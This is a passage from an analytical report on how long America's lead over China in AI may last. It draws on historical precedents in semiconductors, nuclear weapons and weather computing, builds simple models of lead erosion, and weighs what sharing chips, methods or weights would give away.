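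A university system can keep training researchers for decades, even if a particular company or team is lost. DeepSeek's list of contributors grew by 60 percent in little more than a year. If an American company hired DeepSeek's 31 core researchers, DeepSeek would lose their experience, but Chinese universities would keep producing candidates to replace them. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the US, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Few of those graduates will do leading AI research, but they give companies a large pool to choose from.

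Such a system is also slow to copy. A student who starts college in 2026 and then takes five years to earn a doctorate will finish in about 2035. New American programs would therefore add few researchers with doctorates in the next several years.

The US system depends instead on attracting people from other countries, an ability that could disappear much faster than the ability to train them. Only 34 percent of the researchers the Carnegie Endowment found working in the US had gone to college there. About 90 percent of American-educated authors already stay, but they make up just 13 percent of the sample, so better retention would help little. If foreign researchers stopped coming, the people already in the US would remain a large asset for years, but the American share of new researchers would fall almost at once.

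### Compute per researcher

Headcounts also ignore what each researcher has to work with. Dividing the American and Chinese shares of AI compute since 2022 (72 and 10 percent) by the Carnegie Endowment's shares of conference authors gives

(72 / 34.2) / (10 / 40.6) ≈ 8.5,

so the US has about 8.5 times as much compute per author. This is only a rough comparison, because many authors work at universities and many chips serve customers. But it indicates why China's larger number of researchers has not given it the best models.

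The shortage also limits what engineers can learn, because they learn to keep a training run going across tens of thousands of chips mainly by working on clusters that large. Researchers who want to work at that scale have a reason to choose an American employer even when a Chinese company offers the same salary. China's extra researchers are more useful for finding methods that take little compute to develop, and Barnett's catalog suggests that about half of the major innovations behind recent models are of this kind.

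## How earlier technological leads eroded

Data on leading AI models cover only a few years, but older industries have longer records. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 research-intensive American firms in 13 manufacturing industries about how quickly their secrets got out. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

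Technical knowledge reached competitors through channels that varied by industry. In some, engineers changed employers, met at conferences or talked to each other. In others, suppliers and customers passed on what they had seen, and competitors studied patent applications and took products apart. *Cooperation Between Rivals* documents how engineers at competing American steel mills informally traded advice about production.

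Knowing how a product works is easier than making it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield's team found that rivals had imitated about 60 percent of the patented ones within four years. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long companies took to build on one another's work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 for technology. These lags include the time needed to do and publish new research, so they overstate how long the information took to spread. Still, rivals seem to have needed several times longer to use a technology than to find out about it.

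### Practice in making memory chips

Early in production, as many as 90 percent of a new type of chip can be faulty, and experience can bring that below 10 percent. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) estimated how much of what chipmakers learned from experience reached their competitors. They used data on 32 firms' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992.

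The firms' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares:

c_i = p × (1 + s_i / η).

Here p is the price of a chip, s_i is firm i's market share and η, about −1.8, measures how strongly buyers react to price. The cost c_i is what one more chip costs the firm, less the value of the experience gained by making it. A firm with 18 percent of the market would have a cost equal to 90 percent of the price. They then assumed that cost falls as experience grows, and defined experience as

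E_i = Q_i + α(Q_C − Q_i) + γ(Q_W − Q_C),

where Q_i is everything the firm has produced so far, Q_C is its country's total and Q_W is the world's. If firms learned only from their own production, α and γ would both be zero. If they learned equally from everyone's, both would be one.

Irwin and Klenow estimated that a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one. It made no clear difference whether the competitor was in the same country or abroad. Each doubling of experience reduced costs by about 20 percent. Many people at the time believed that Japanese firms learned faster than American ones, but Irwin and Klenow found no sign of this.

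These numbers limit how much protection practice gives a leader. If a leader has made 100 million chips of a new type and a newcomer has made none, the newcomer starts with the equivalent of about 30 million chips' experience. Its costs would then be

(100 / 30)^0.32 ≈ 1.47

times the leader's. That is a serious handicap, but one that a government could cover with subsidies while the newcomer gains experience of its own.

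The advantage also rarely carried over to the next generation of chips, and each generation lasted three to five years. Experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64K chips, seven new companies entered and five left.

The estimates don't show how the knowledge spread. It could have passed through joint ventures, job changes or conversations between engineers. Goldberg (2025), in *Industrial Policy in Chips*, also estimates large learning effects across borders, and some from one technology to the next. But she warns that governments can't count on these spillovers, because they result from companies' decisions in a global industry. The US and its allies now restrict some of the trade that used to spread this knowledge.

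### Engineers who left TSMC

The career of the engineer Liang Mong-song shows that the effect of hiring a skilled engineer depends heavily on the company that hires him. Liang left the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. In early 2015 Samsung began mass production of 14-nanometer chips, slightly ahead of TSMC's comparable 16-nanometer chips. (A lower number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.) TSMC sued, and Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but by then Samsung was already selling the chips.

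In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors. SMIC began producing 14-nanometer chips in 2019, more than four years after Samsung. TSMC started mass-producing 7-nanometer chips in 2018, and SMIC's appeared in cryptocurrency-mining machines by 2022 and in a Huawei phone in 2023. SMIC kept advancing under Liang but stayed four or five years behind.

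Samsung was already one of the world's largest chipmakers and could buy the same machines as TSMC. It had also been developing new processes with IBM, so Liang's contribution is hard to isolate. SMIC had less experience and could not buy the newest lithography machines. It had to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, and each extra pass adds another chance of error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's reported yield at 7 nanometers was below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. SMIC would therefore need at least 1.8 times as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

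*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that part of what engineers learn while developing a manufacturing process applies only to the plant where they developed it, and is lost when a company moves the process. A company can recover more of this knowledge if it also moves its own staff and suppliers. Goldberg (2024) reported that TSMC's Arizona plant was on track to meet its production targets for 2025, although many observers had doubted that the company could repeat its success there.

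Lawsuits can also limit what departing employees pass on. SSTI, an American organization that promotes regional innovation, describes a study of the chip industry that found a company's reputation for suing discouraged former employees from using its knowledge elsewhere. The effect was strongest when the new employer was too small to pay for a legal fight. Samsung could afford one, and a state-backed Chinese project has even less to fear from a foreign court.

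### Former ASML engineers and extreme-ultraviolet light

The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, at about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers in a secret Shenzhen laboratory reverse-engineered the company's machines and completed a prototype in early 2025. Its main sources are two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, who said the work would have been nearly impossible without those engineers.

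China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Some recruits worked under false names. ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer for stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with government support.

By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. It was many times larger than ASML's machines, and the team was struggling to obtain optics as precise as those of the German company Carl Zeiss. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machines focus it with mirrors, which take Zeiss months to make. An engineer who installed these mirrors at ASML would not necessarily know how to make one, so the Shenzhen team salvages parts from older machines and buys others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components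 apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk.

ASML also depended on others for its light source. According to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, ASML worked on the source for more than 20 years with the American company Cymer, which it eventually bought, and the German laser maker TRUMPF. In October 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex announced a source with an output of about 15 watts, while commercial machines need roughly 500 watts. All else equal, the weaker source would take about 33 times as long to print each wafer. The startup used a 1,000-watt laser, so at the same efficiency it would need a laser of about 33,000 watts to reach an output of 500 watts, and a far more powerful laser creates problems with heat and debris.

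The Chinese government wants the Shenzhen prototype to make working chips by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Experts quoted by The Tribune doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within a decade. Both could be right, since making a few working chips is much easier than mass-producing them reliably. The first commercial chips came in 2019, 18 years after ASML built its first prototype. If having a machine to copy halved that time, China would reach the same point around 2034.

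China has made more progress with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older technology that SMIC uses. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools* reports plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's, but they would give Chinese factories another source of equipment if the Netherlands further restricted sales or repairs. Relying on immature tools would put a large investment at risk, since a new chip factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024).

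### Two followers of the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union followed the US to the atomic bomb with the help of stolen plans. Britain also followed, with the help of about two dozen scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, before a 1946 law ended American cooperation.

| Country | Start of full-scale program | First large plutonium reactor | First test | Total time |
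|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | August 1942 | September 1944 | July 1945 | 2 years 11 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | June 1948 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1950 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each spent between 65 and 71 percent of the time it took to build their first atomic bomb getting their first large reactor running. They then needed months more to produce and extract enough plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi see the followers' slow progress as a sign that they lacked tacit knowledge. But Britain employed people who had acquired it at Los Alamos, and it still took the longest. It had less money than the superpowers, and the US had kept British scientists out of its plutonium factories, so their experience didn't cover the slowest part of the work.

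A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months in building an atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway later estimated that they saved one to two years. Without them, by his estimate, the program would have taken five or six years, so they shortened it by 20 to 33 percent. These estimates can't be checked directly, but Soviet physicists did test a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, two years after testing a copy of the American one.

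The saving was limited because designing the bomb and producing plutonium went on side by side. The time to a first test was therefore roughly

max(time to design the bomb, time to produce the plutonium) + time to assemble it.

If a country designs a bomb while it produces the plutonium, and the plutonium takes four years, a stolen design that cuts the design work from three years to one doesn't make the bomb ready any sooner. Soviet spies also obtained information about reactors and plutonium extraction, which could save more time.

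### Early weather forecasts by computer

The method for forecasting weather by computer was public, and countries competed for machines and people. In 1950 the meteorologist Jule Charney, the mathematician John von Neumann and a colleague published the first weather forecasts calculated by an electronic computer, the American ENIAC. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, traces how long five countries took to turn such forecasts into a regular service.

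| Country | First computer dedicated to forecasting | First regular forecasts | Years after the 1950 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 | 4 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 | 5 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 | 9 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 | 13 |
| Britain | 1959 | 1965 | 15 |

Four of the five started in the year they got their computer. Japan had the skill long before the hardware. Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University published its first papers on the method in 1950, and one of his students spent two years with Charney's team. But the Japanese weather agency couldn't afford a computer until 1959. Almost a dozen members of the group moved to American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s, partly because Japan had so few jobs for them.

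Britain had a computer for six years before it began regular computer forecasts in 1965. Its British-made Ferranti Meteor performed about 300 calculations per second, compared with 12,000 for Japan's IBM machine. The head of the British research program also preferred a more realistic model of the atmosphere that needed more computation. The regular forecasts ran on a machine about 200 times as fast as the Meteor and began under a new director, who announced the launch over his staff's objections.

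Institutions also mattered. A weather agency that believed in the method was more likely to buy a computer, which may explain part of the match between the two dates.

Sweden was the first country to forecast weather routinely by computer because it had both the meteorologists and the machine. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had led American meteorology for years, returned home after the war and invited former colleagues to join him. In 1948 the US signaled that it would tightly control computer exports, so Sweden built its own computer, based largely on von Neumann's design. By the end of 1953 it was briefly the fastest in the world. When the US relaxed its controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM crushed the Swedish computer industry.

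Sweden's experience supports the argument that export controls encourage foreign production and that sales discourage it. But Sweden needed only one computer, which a small team could build, whereas China needs millions of chips.

### How the delays compare with AI

| Part of an AI lead | Closest precedent | Delay in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Secret methods | Mansfield's manufacturing firms | About a year for rivals to learn the details |
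| Skill in running large training clusters | Memory chip production | Usually little advantage after a three- to five-year generation |
| Stolen methods | The Soviet bomb | Theft saved one to two years out of five or six |
| Published methods that need a lot of compute | Weather forecasting | 4 to 15 years, mostly spent waiting for a suitable computer |
| Chip production | EUV lithography | 18 years from ASML's first prototype to commercial chips |

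AI methods probably leak in less than the year that Mansfield's firms reported, because developers can test their guesses quickly. The final training runs for DeepSeek's reasoning models took 12 days, while a wafer spends about three months in an advanced chip factory. DeepSeek needed at most four months to work out a method like o1's.

AI products also reveal more about themselves, which makes distillation possible. Someone who opens a chip can photograph its circuits but can't see the temperatures, chemicals and sequence of steps that produced them. Well-hidden AI methods, such as ways of filtering data, are more like these factory secrets and may stay secret for longer than Mansfield's year.

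Running a large cluster and making memory chips are both skills learned through practice, and both partly spread to competitors. But memory chip makers could build their own factories and practice there, while China's chip shortage limits its practice on large clusters. A lead in running clusters could therefore last longer than leads in memory chips did.

Theft could save China a larger share of the time needed to catch up in AI than it saved the Soviet Union in building the atomic bomb. Chinese companies already have the data centers and engineers to test a stolen method almost immediately, and stealing a model's weights would save even more time. But a stolen model is out of date within months, much sooner than the first Soviet bomb, which kept its military value for years.

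The weather case best fits methods like the transformer, which anyone can read about but which are more useful to developers with more compute. A Japanese meteorologist in 1955 had no practical way to use an American computer from Tokyo, but Chinese developers could rent American chips abroad until November 2026. The shortage of chips in China was therefore less of an obstacle for them than the shortage of computers in Japan was for Syono's group.

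Lithography is both a precedent for the AI race and a part of it, because the chips behind the American lead are made with ASML's machines. Recruiting more of ASML's former staff would help China with the parts of the machine that ASML designs. China would still need its own equivalents of Zeiss, Cymer and TRUMPF, and then years of operating the machines in a factory to reduce the number of faulty chips.

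## Models of how long a lead lasts

A historical delay measures how long one follower took to match one achievement. How long a country stays ahead also depends on how far it advances during that delay. Simple mathematical models can combine the two and show which assumptions a forecast of the American lead depends on.

### Cheaper training helps both sides

Cheaper training lets followers afford old capabilities and leaders afford better ones, the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe.

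Suppose a new capability costs $100 million to train today, better methods cut the compute it needs by a factor of three each year, and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years. The cost then falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year. A company with $10 million to spend can reach the same capability after 19 months, and a university group with $100,000 can reach it after almost five years. By then the capability has spread widely, but the original developer's $100 million buys 1,000 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, and 1,000 times as much as the university group's $100,000 buys.

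This example assumes that everyone's budget stays fixed and that everyone has the same methods. In practice, leading developers have raised their spending faster than others. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, far more than GPT-3 three years earlier. Leaders can also keep their best methods secret. Some, such as Google, design their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than outside customers pay. Pilz and colleagues expect all three advantages to widen the gap.

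A lead in AI narrows when a task has a performance ceiling. Recognizing rare words better doesn't improve a voice-control program that only has to recognize a fixed list of commands, so a cheaper rival soon does the job equally well. The leader may still keep its customers if it has built the model into office software that they don't want to replace.

Capability thresholds favor the leader. A language model trained with very little compute can't write coherent sentences, but one trained with more can work as a chatbot. While only one developer is past such a threshold, it has a monopoly, even if it has only slightly more compute than its rivals.

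### Tests with a top score and tests without one

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when a follower eventually catches up. They compare a leader whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a developer whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and shared methods, so effective compute grows by a factor of g_L per year for the leader and by a smaller factor, g_F, for the follower. If P(C) is the score of a model trained with effective compute C, the follower catches up on that measure when

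P(g_L^t × C_0) − P(g_F^t × C_0) → 0

as the number of years t increases, where C_0 is the effective compute that both start with. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this always happens if the score has an upper limit. If it has none, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. (This second result also requires the score to grow fairly smoothly.)

The percentage of correct answers on a test has an upper limit. The length of the tasks a model can complete does not. If a task takes n independent steps and the model fails at each with a small probability ε, the longest task it completes with probability q has about

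n = −ln(q) / ε

steps. Suppose the leader's model fails at one step in 1,000 and the follower's at one in 500. On a ten-step task, they succeed 99 and 98 percent of the time. The longest task that each completes half the time has about 690 steps for the leader and 350 for the follower. If both then reduce their failure rates tenfold, the difference on the ten-step task shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point. The difference in task length grows from about 350 steps to 3,500. An office that uses AI to fill in forms could treat the two models as equals, but a laboratory that wants AI to run long research projects could not.

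Even when catching up is certain, it can take a long time. One common measure is the avoidable part of a model's error in predicting text, and halving it takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose two developers start level and, as in the earlier example, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold per year while the follower's grows 4.2-fold. The gap between their errors widens for about three years and then narrows, but after ten years it is still 40 percent of its peak.

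Keeping methods secret lengthens the delay. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their result holds in the long run provided shared progress in methods doesn't stop completely. Strictly speaking, cheaper hardware alone would be enough for it to hold. But a follower that gained only from cheaper hardware would not catch up in any period that matters to a government. In this example, the gap would peak after almost six years and would still be nearly 90 percent of its peak after ten.

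Chinese developers are better off than the follower in this comparison because their budgets are growing. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls only delay a rival if performance has a ceiling, but can sustain a gap if it doesn't.

### A small model of erosion

The model in this section is an illustration, not an estimate. Let a be the natural logarithm of the leader's know-how divided by the follower's. It changes according to

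da/dt = d − λa,

where d is the rate at which the leader pulls ahead by discovering methods faster, and λ is the rate at which its advantage leaks away. A larger advantage leaks faster, because the follower has more to copy. The advantage stops changing when d = λa, so it settles at

a = d / λ.

Compute doesn't leak in this way. The logarithm of the compute ratio between the two countries changes only at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates, so the ratio stays the same if both grow equally fast.

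In this example, the leader has ten times the follower's compute, d is 0.69 per year, λ is 2 per year, and effective compute grows 15-fold per year. With d = 0.69, the leader's know-how advantage would double every year if nothing leaked. That rate is plausible for a tenfold compute ratio. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast. If the leader's methods improve threefold per year, d is then about 0.75. With λ = 2, half of any know-how advantage leaks away in about four months. DeepSeek needed at most that long to work out a method like o1's.

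The lag follows in three steps:

1. The know-how advantage settles at a = 0.69 / 2 = 0.345, so the leader's methods are e^0.345, or about 1.4, times as efficient.
2. Adding the logarithm of the compute ratio gives ln 10 + 0.345 = 2.65, which means that the leader has about 14 times as much effective compute.
3. Dividing by the yearly growth gives 2.65 / ln 15 = 0.98 years, or about 12 months.

The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions.

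| Case | Compute ratio | λ per year | Yearly growth of effective compute | Long-run know-how ratio | Long-run lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 15-fold | 1.4 | 12 months |
| Better secrecy | 10 | 0.5 | 15-fold | 4.0 | 16 months |
| Equal compute | 1 | 2 | 15-fold | 1.4 | 1.5 months |
| Equal compute, better secrecy | 1 | 0.5 | 15-fold | 4.0 | 6 months |
| Slower progress | 10 | 2 | 5-fold | 1.4 | 20 months |

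Compute accounts for about 10 of the 12 months in the starting case. Secrecy matters less. If the leader cut λ from 2 to 0.5 overnight, the lag would be only 13.5 months after a year, because the leader would need time to build up new secrets.

The follower's lag lengthens steadily when the leader's compute grows faster. If the leader's compute grew 2.5-fold per year and the follower's 1.7-fold, the lag would increase by about 1.7 months every year.

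### A leader that stops

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a similar equation to study a leader that stops developing better models. The follower's capability F_B rises toward the leader's capability F according to

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B).

The second term represents methods spreading from the leader, and δ is about 0.11 per month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and slows down. A follower six months behind therefore takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

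Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements, and chose the equation's parameters to match them. With those parameters, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. The model is useful mainly for showing how the 12-month catch-up time depends on compute. A follower that started six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. If both countries paused for two years but kept adding chips, the follower could catch up less than six months after it resumed.

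*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example of how growing compute makes an old lead easier to overcome. Compute doubles every six months, and the leading laboratory uses half of its compute for research. A second laboratory has the same total compute but starts a year later. By then each laboratory has four times as much compute, so the second can repeat the leader's earlier work with an eighth of its own.

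### Why observed lags are shorter than 12 months

Chinese models have recently been four to eight months behind American ones. This may be because the compute ratio between leading models is smaller than the ratio between companies or countries. If Chinese developers concentrated their chips on a few models and trained each with a third of the compute used for a leading American model, the lag would be about six months.

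Distillation could also explain the difference, since a threefold saving in compute would shorten the lag by about five months. The two explanations can't both apply in full, because together they would leave a lag of under two months.

Having researchers as good as America's would do little by itself to shorten China's lag. If Chinese developers discovered methods as fast as American developers do, d would be zero, and the lag would still be ten months. They would have to discover methods much faster than the Americans to reduce it to seven.

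Observed lags may also understate the American lead because they compare released models, and American companies may hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

### Whether a follower can make up for ten times less compute

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026, it argued that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the leader's advantage is still more than tenfold.

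Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to innovate faster than leaders. Leaders can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI also developed many of the most important methods, including the transformer and reasoning models. Scarcity could still make followers more inventive. A company with few chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while a leader may avoid them because it has more to lose from a failed run.

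Copying helps leaders as well as followers, and its effects seem too small to cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of ten. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. Market value isn't directly comparable with compute savings, but the estimate doesn't suggest a tenfold effect. Distillation more clearly favors followers, but it probably saves them less than a factor of ten.

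Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, although a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. It thought the gap between the US and China was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. The American rule of November 2026 against renting chips to Chinese companies makes the gap even less likely to narrow. Over a longer period, the gap depends largely on how many chips China can make.

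### Whether automated research makes a lead compound

If AI systems do more of the research, a leader's chips could also increase its lead in know-how. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, that AI systems will increasingly run these experiments, and that a compute advantage therefore "compounds into algorithmic advantage". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same feedback loop, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further.

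The erosion model can include this loop with one more term:

da/dt = d + κa − λa,

where κ measures how much an existing advantage in know-how speeds up further discovery. If κ is smaller than λ, the advantage settles at d / (λ − κ). If κ is larger, the advantage keeps growing.

With κ = 1 and λ = 2, the know-how ratio settles at 2 instead of 1.4, and the lag increases by only about a month. But if better secrecy cut λ to 0.5, the same κ would make the lead grow without limit. Secrecy is therefore much more valuable to a leader with automated research than to one without it, for whom it added four months to the lag in the table.

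Nobody has measured κ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates a related threshold for a single developer. Under its assumptions, progress keeps accelerating by itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Even if Anthropic's models had made its research four times as productive, which the paper describes as very likely an overestimate, the gain would be 9 percent per point. The paper calls this calibration very rough. A lead can also grow below the threshold, since the leader's research could still speed up more than the follower's.

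Compute and time may also limit how much additional researchers speed up progress. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a model in which AI increases the research workforce 1,000-fold and each AI worker is as good as the best human researchers. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the workers have to share the compute for experiments. At that rate of diminishing returns, a leader with ten times as many AI researchers would progress about three times as fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that long training runs take time regardless of the number of researchers.

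A follower may also be able to use the leader's automated researchers. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research. A leader that sells access to its best research model therefore speeds up its rivals' research too.

Leaks might even help the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates rival blocs using a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Progress sustains itself if the number is above one. Each bloc alone is below one, but advances that pass between the leading blocs raise the number for the whole network to about 1.15. In the simulation, a leader that stopped all exchange would slow its own progress as well as its rival's. The scenario distinguishes possible mechanisms but doesn't estimate how real countries behave.

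Faster research can also shorten the follower's lag while the leader's advantage in effective compute grows. Suppose automation makes discovery three times as fast in both countries and λ stays at 2. Methods then improve 27-fold per year, and d rises to about 2.1. The know-how ratio doubles to 2.8, which gives the leader 28 times the follower's effective compute instead of 14. But effective compute grows 135-fold per year, so the lag falls from 12 months to about eight. Observers who track only the lag during such an acceleration could wrongly conclude that the lead is shrinking.

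In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from automated research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to become decisive within a few years. The evidence from 2026 makes it plausible that automation will widen the American lead in know-how, but doesn't show that the lead has begun to compound.

### What the forecasts assume

Anthropic forecasts that the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if governments tighten chip controls and curb distillation. Anthropic has a financial interest in both policies, since they would restrict its Chinese competitors and stop them from copying its models.

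The erosion model easily reproduces the lower end of this range. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the US about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With that advantage, the model gives a lag of 12 months if λ = 2 and 17 months if λ = 0.5. A 24-month lag would require about 225 times as much effective compute, so American methods would also have to be about 20 times as efficient as Chinese ones. If progress slowed to fivefold per year, the lag could approach two years without such a large advantage. But Anthropic expects progress to accelerate, which would make a 24-month lag harder to reach.

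*Why America Wins* defends an earlier scenario by the same group, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. The lag is this short because, in the scenario, China pools most of its chips in one national project. That project has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, and the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. For a compute ratio between 1.5 and 2 and the same know-how advantage as before, the erosion model gives a lag of three to five months.

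After that, the AI Futures Project expects chip enforcement to determine how long the American lead lasts. The lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement stays weak, but lasts until 2035 or beyond if it becomes strict. The weak-enforcement forecast now looks too favorable to China. It assumed that China would keep about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips, but newer estimates put the share inside the country at 9 or 10 percent, and Chinese production is still far behind in 2030 even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. The AI Futures Project says it worries most about AI systems with the wrong goals and would prefer both countries to stop racing. It also concedes that China will be in a strong position if automated research takes off only in the 2030s.

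Li Cheng, who directs a research center on China at the University of Hong Kong, gives a much longer period. He and two co-authors wrote that China could dismantle American dominance within 10 to 20 years, according to Chow in *US AI dominance vulnerable to China amid long-term ‘structural challenges’, scholar says*. They cite China's strengths in energy and applications and its cheap open-source models. Their forecast covers the whole industry, including chips and data centers, so it doesn't conflict with a lag of a few months between models.

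*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the commercial research firm Rhodium Group, takes an even broader view. It compares China with a bloc of the US and its partners in eight layers of technology, from raw materials to applications. The American bloc dominates chips and cloud computing, and China dominates raw materials and connected devices. The report rates the two sides' AI models as equal, partly because it considers how widely people use them as well as how capable they are.

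The report then describes two possible worlds in 2035 without giving either a probability. In one, the allies pool their markets and keep expanding their lead in total compute, without trying to freeze Chinese chipmaking at its current level. In the other, the US alienates its partners, and China's robots and vehicles collect data from the physical world that improve its models. The scenarios support the coalition the report recommends, so they are better read as arguments for a policy than as forecasts. They do include a risk that the erosion model omits. If progress comes to depend on data from factories and machines, a lead in chips could lose some of its value even though nobody has matched it.

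*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI advantages last for months, not decades. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses this argument to oppose giving up safety rules for speed. His main evidence is that the best American model's lead on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

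MMLU has a maximum score, so the gap would eventually have closed even if the compute ratio had stayed the same. Abiri is right that rivals soon match a particular capability, which weakens the case for accepting permanent risks to get it first. But rivals can do this without ending the lead, which American developers have held on the ECI since 2023.

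## What sharing each part would give away

A leader that shares part of its lead loses only the advantage it would otherwise have kept. If rivals would work out a method next month anyway, a leader that publishes it today loses one month of exclusive use, however valuable the method is, but if they would never have found it, the leader loses the entire benefit. Similarly, the leader loses less by selling a chip to a buyer who would otherwise have smuggled one in than by selling it to a buyer with no other source.

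### The cost of a secret and the cost of chips

The formula for the lag turns such losses into months. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold per year and the leader has a secret method that makes its compute 1.5 times as productive. The method adds

log 1.5 / log 15 ≈ 0.15 years,

or about 1.8 months, to the lead. If secrets of this kind leak after six months on average, publishing this one shortens the lead by 1.8 months for about half a year. After that, the leader is where it would have been anyway.

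In the starting case of the erosion model, a secret also lasts six months on average. But a secret that has already lasted two years is probably hard to discover. The leader could expect to keep it for more than another six months, and so would lose more by disclosing it.

For chips, suppose the leader has ten million and the follower one million. If the leader ships 830,000 of its own, it keeps 9.17 million and the follower has 1.83 million, so the ratio falls from ten to five. This costs the leader

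log 2 / log 15 ≈ 0.26 years,

or about three months. The leader has given away 8 percent of its chips and lost 30 percent of the ten-month lead that they provided. Nearly all of the loss comes from the follower's gain, because 830,000 chips almost double the follower's stock but make little difference to the leader's.

The loss lasts as long as the ratio stays at five. If the leader ships chips only once and both countries' own stocks grow 2.5-fold per year, the loss falls to 1.4 months after one year and 0.6 months after two. To keep the ratio at five, shipments would have to grow as fast as the stocks. Permission to buy chips every year can therefore shrink the lead much more than a single large sale.

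### Six ways to share

The table compares six things a leader could offer. "Hosted compute" means chips that stay in the leader's data centers while the follower uses them over the internet.

| What the leader shares | Can it take this back? | How long the value lasts | What else the follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered access to hosted compute | Yes, but not the models already trained on it | As long as access continues | Practice in running large clusters |
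| Shipped chips | No | Three to six years, as a shrinking share of the total | Hardware to take apart, and access to the maker's software |
| Published methods | No | Weeks to years, until something better replaces them | Ideas for further methods |
| Model weights | No | Until the follower's own models are as good | The model's design, and a teacher for distillation |
| Data | No | Long for archives, short for records of use | Clues to how the leader filters data |
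| Joint research teams | Only future work | A few years for specific methods, longer for general skill | Tacit skill and personal contacts |

Hosted compute gives the leader the most control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring remote access to chips under export law, but Anthropic noted that the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The interim rule of November 2026 ended much of this access without the need to recover any chips, but such a rule could not disable the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own.

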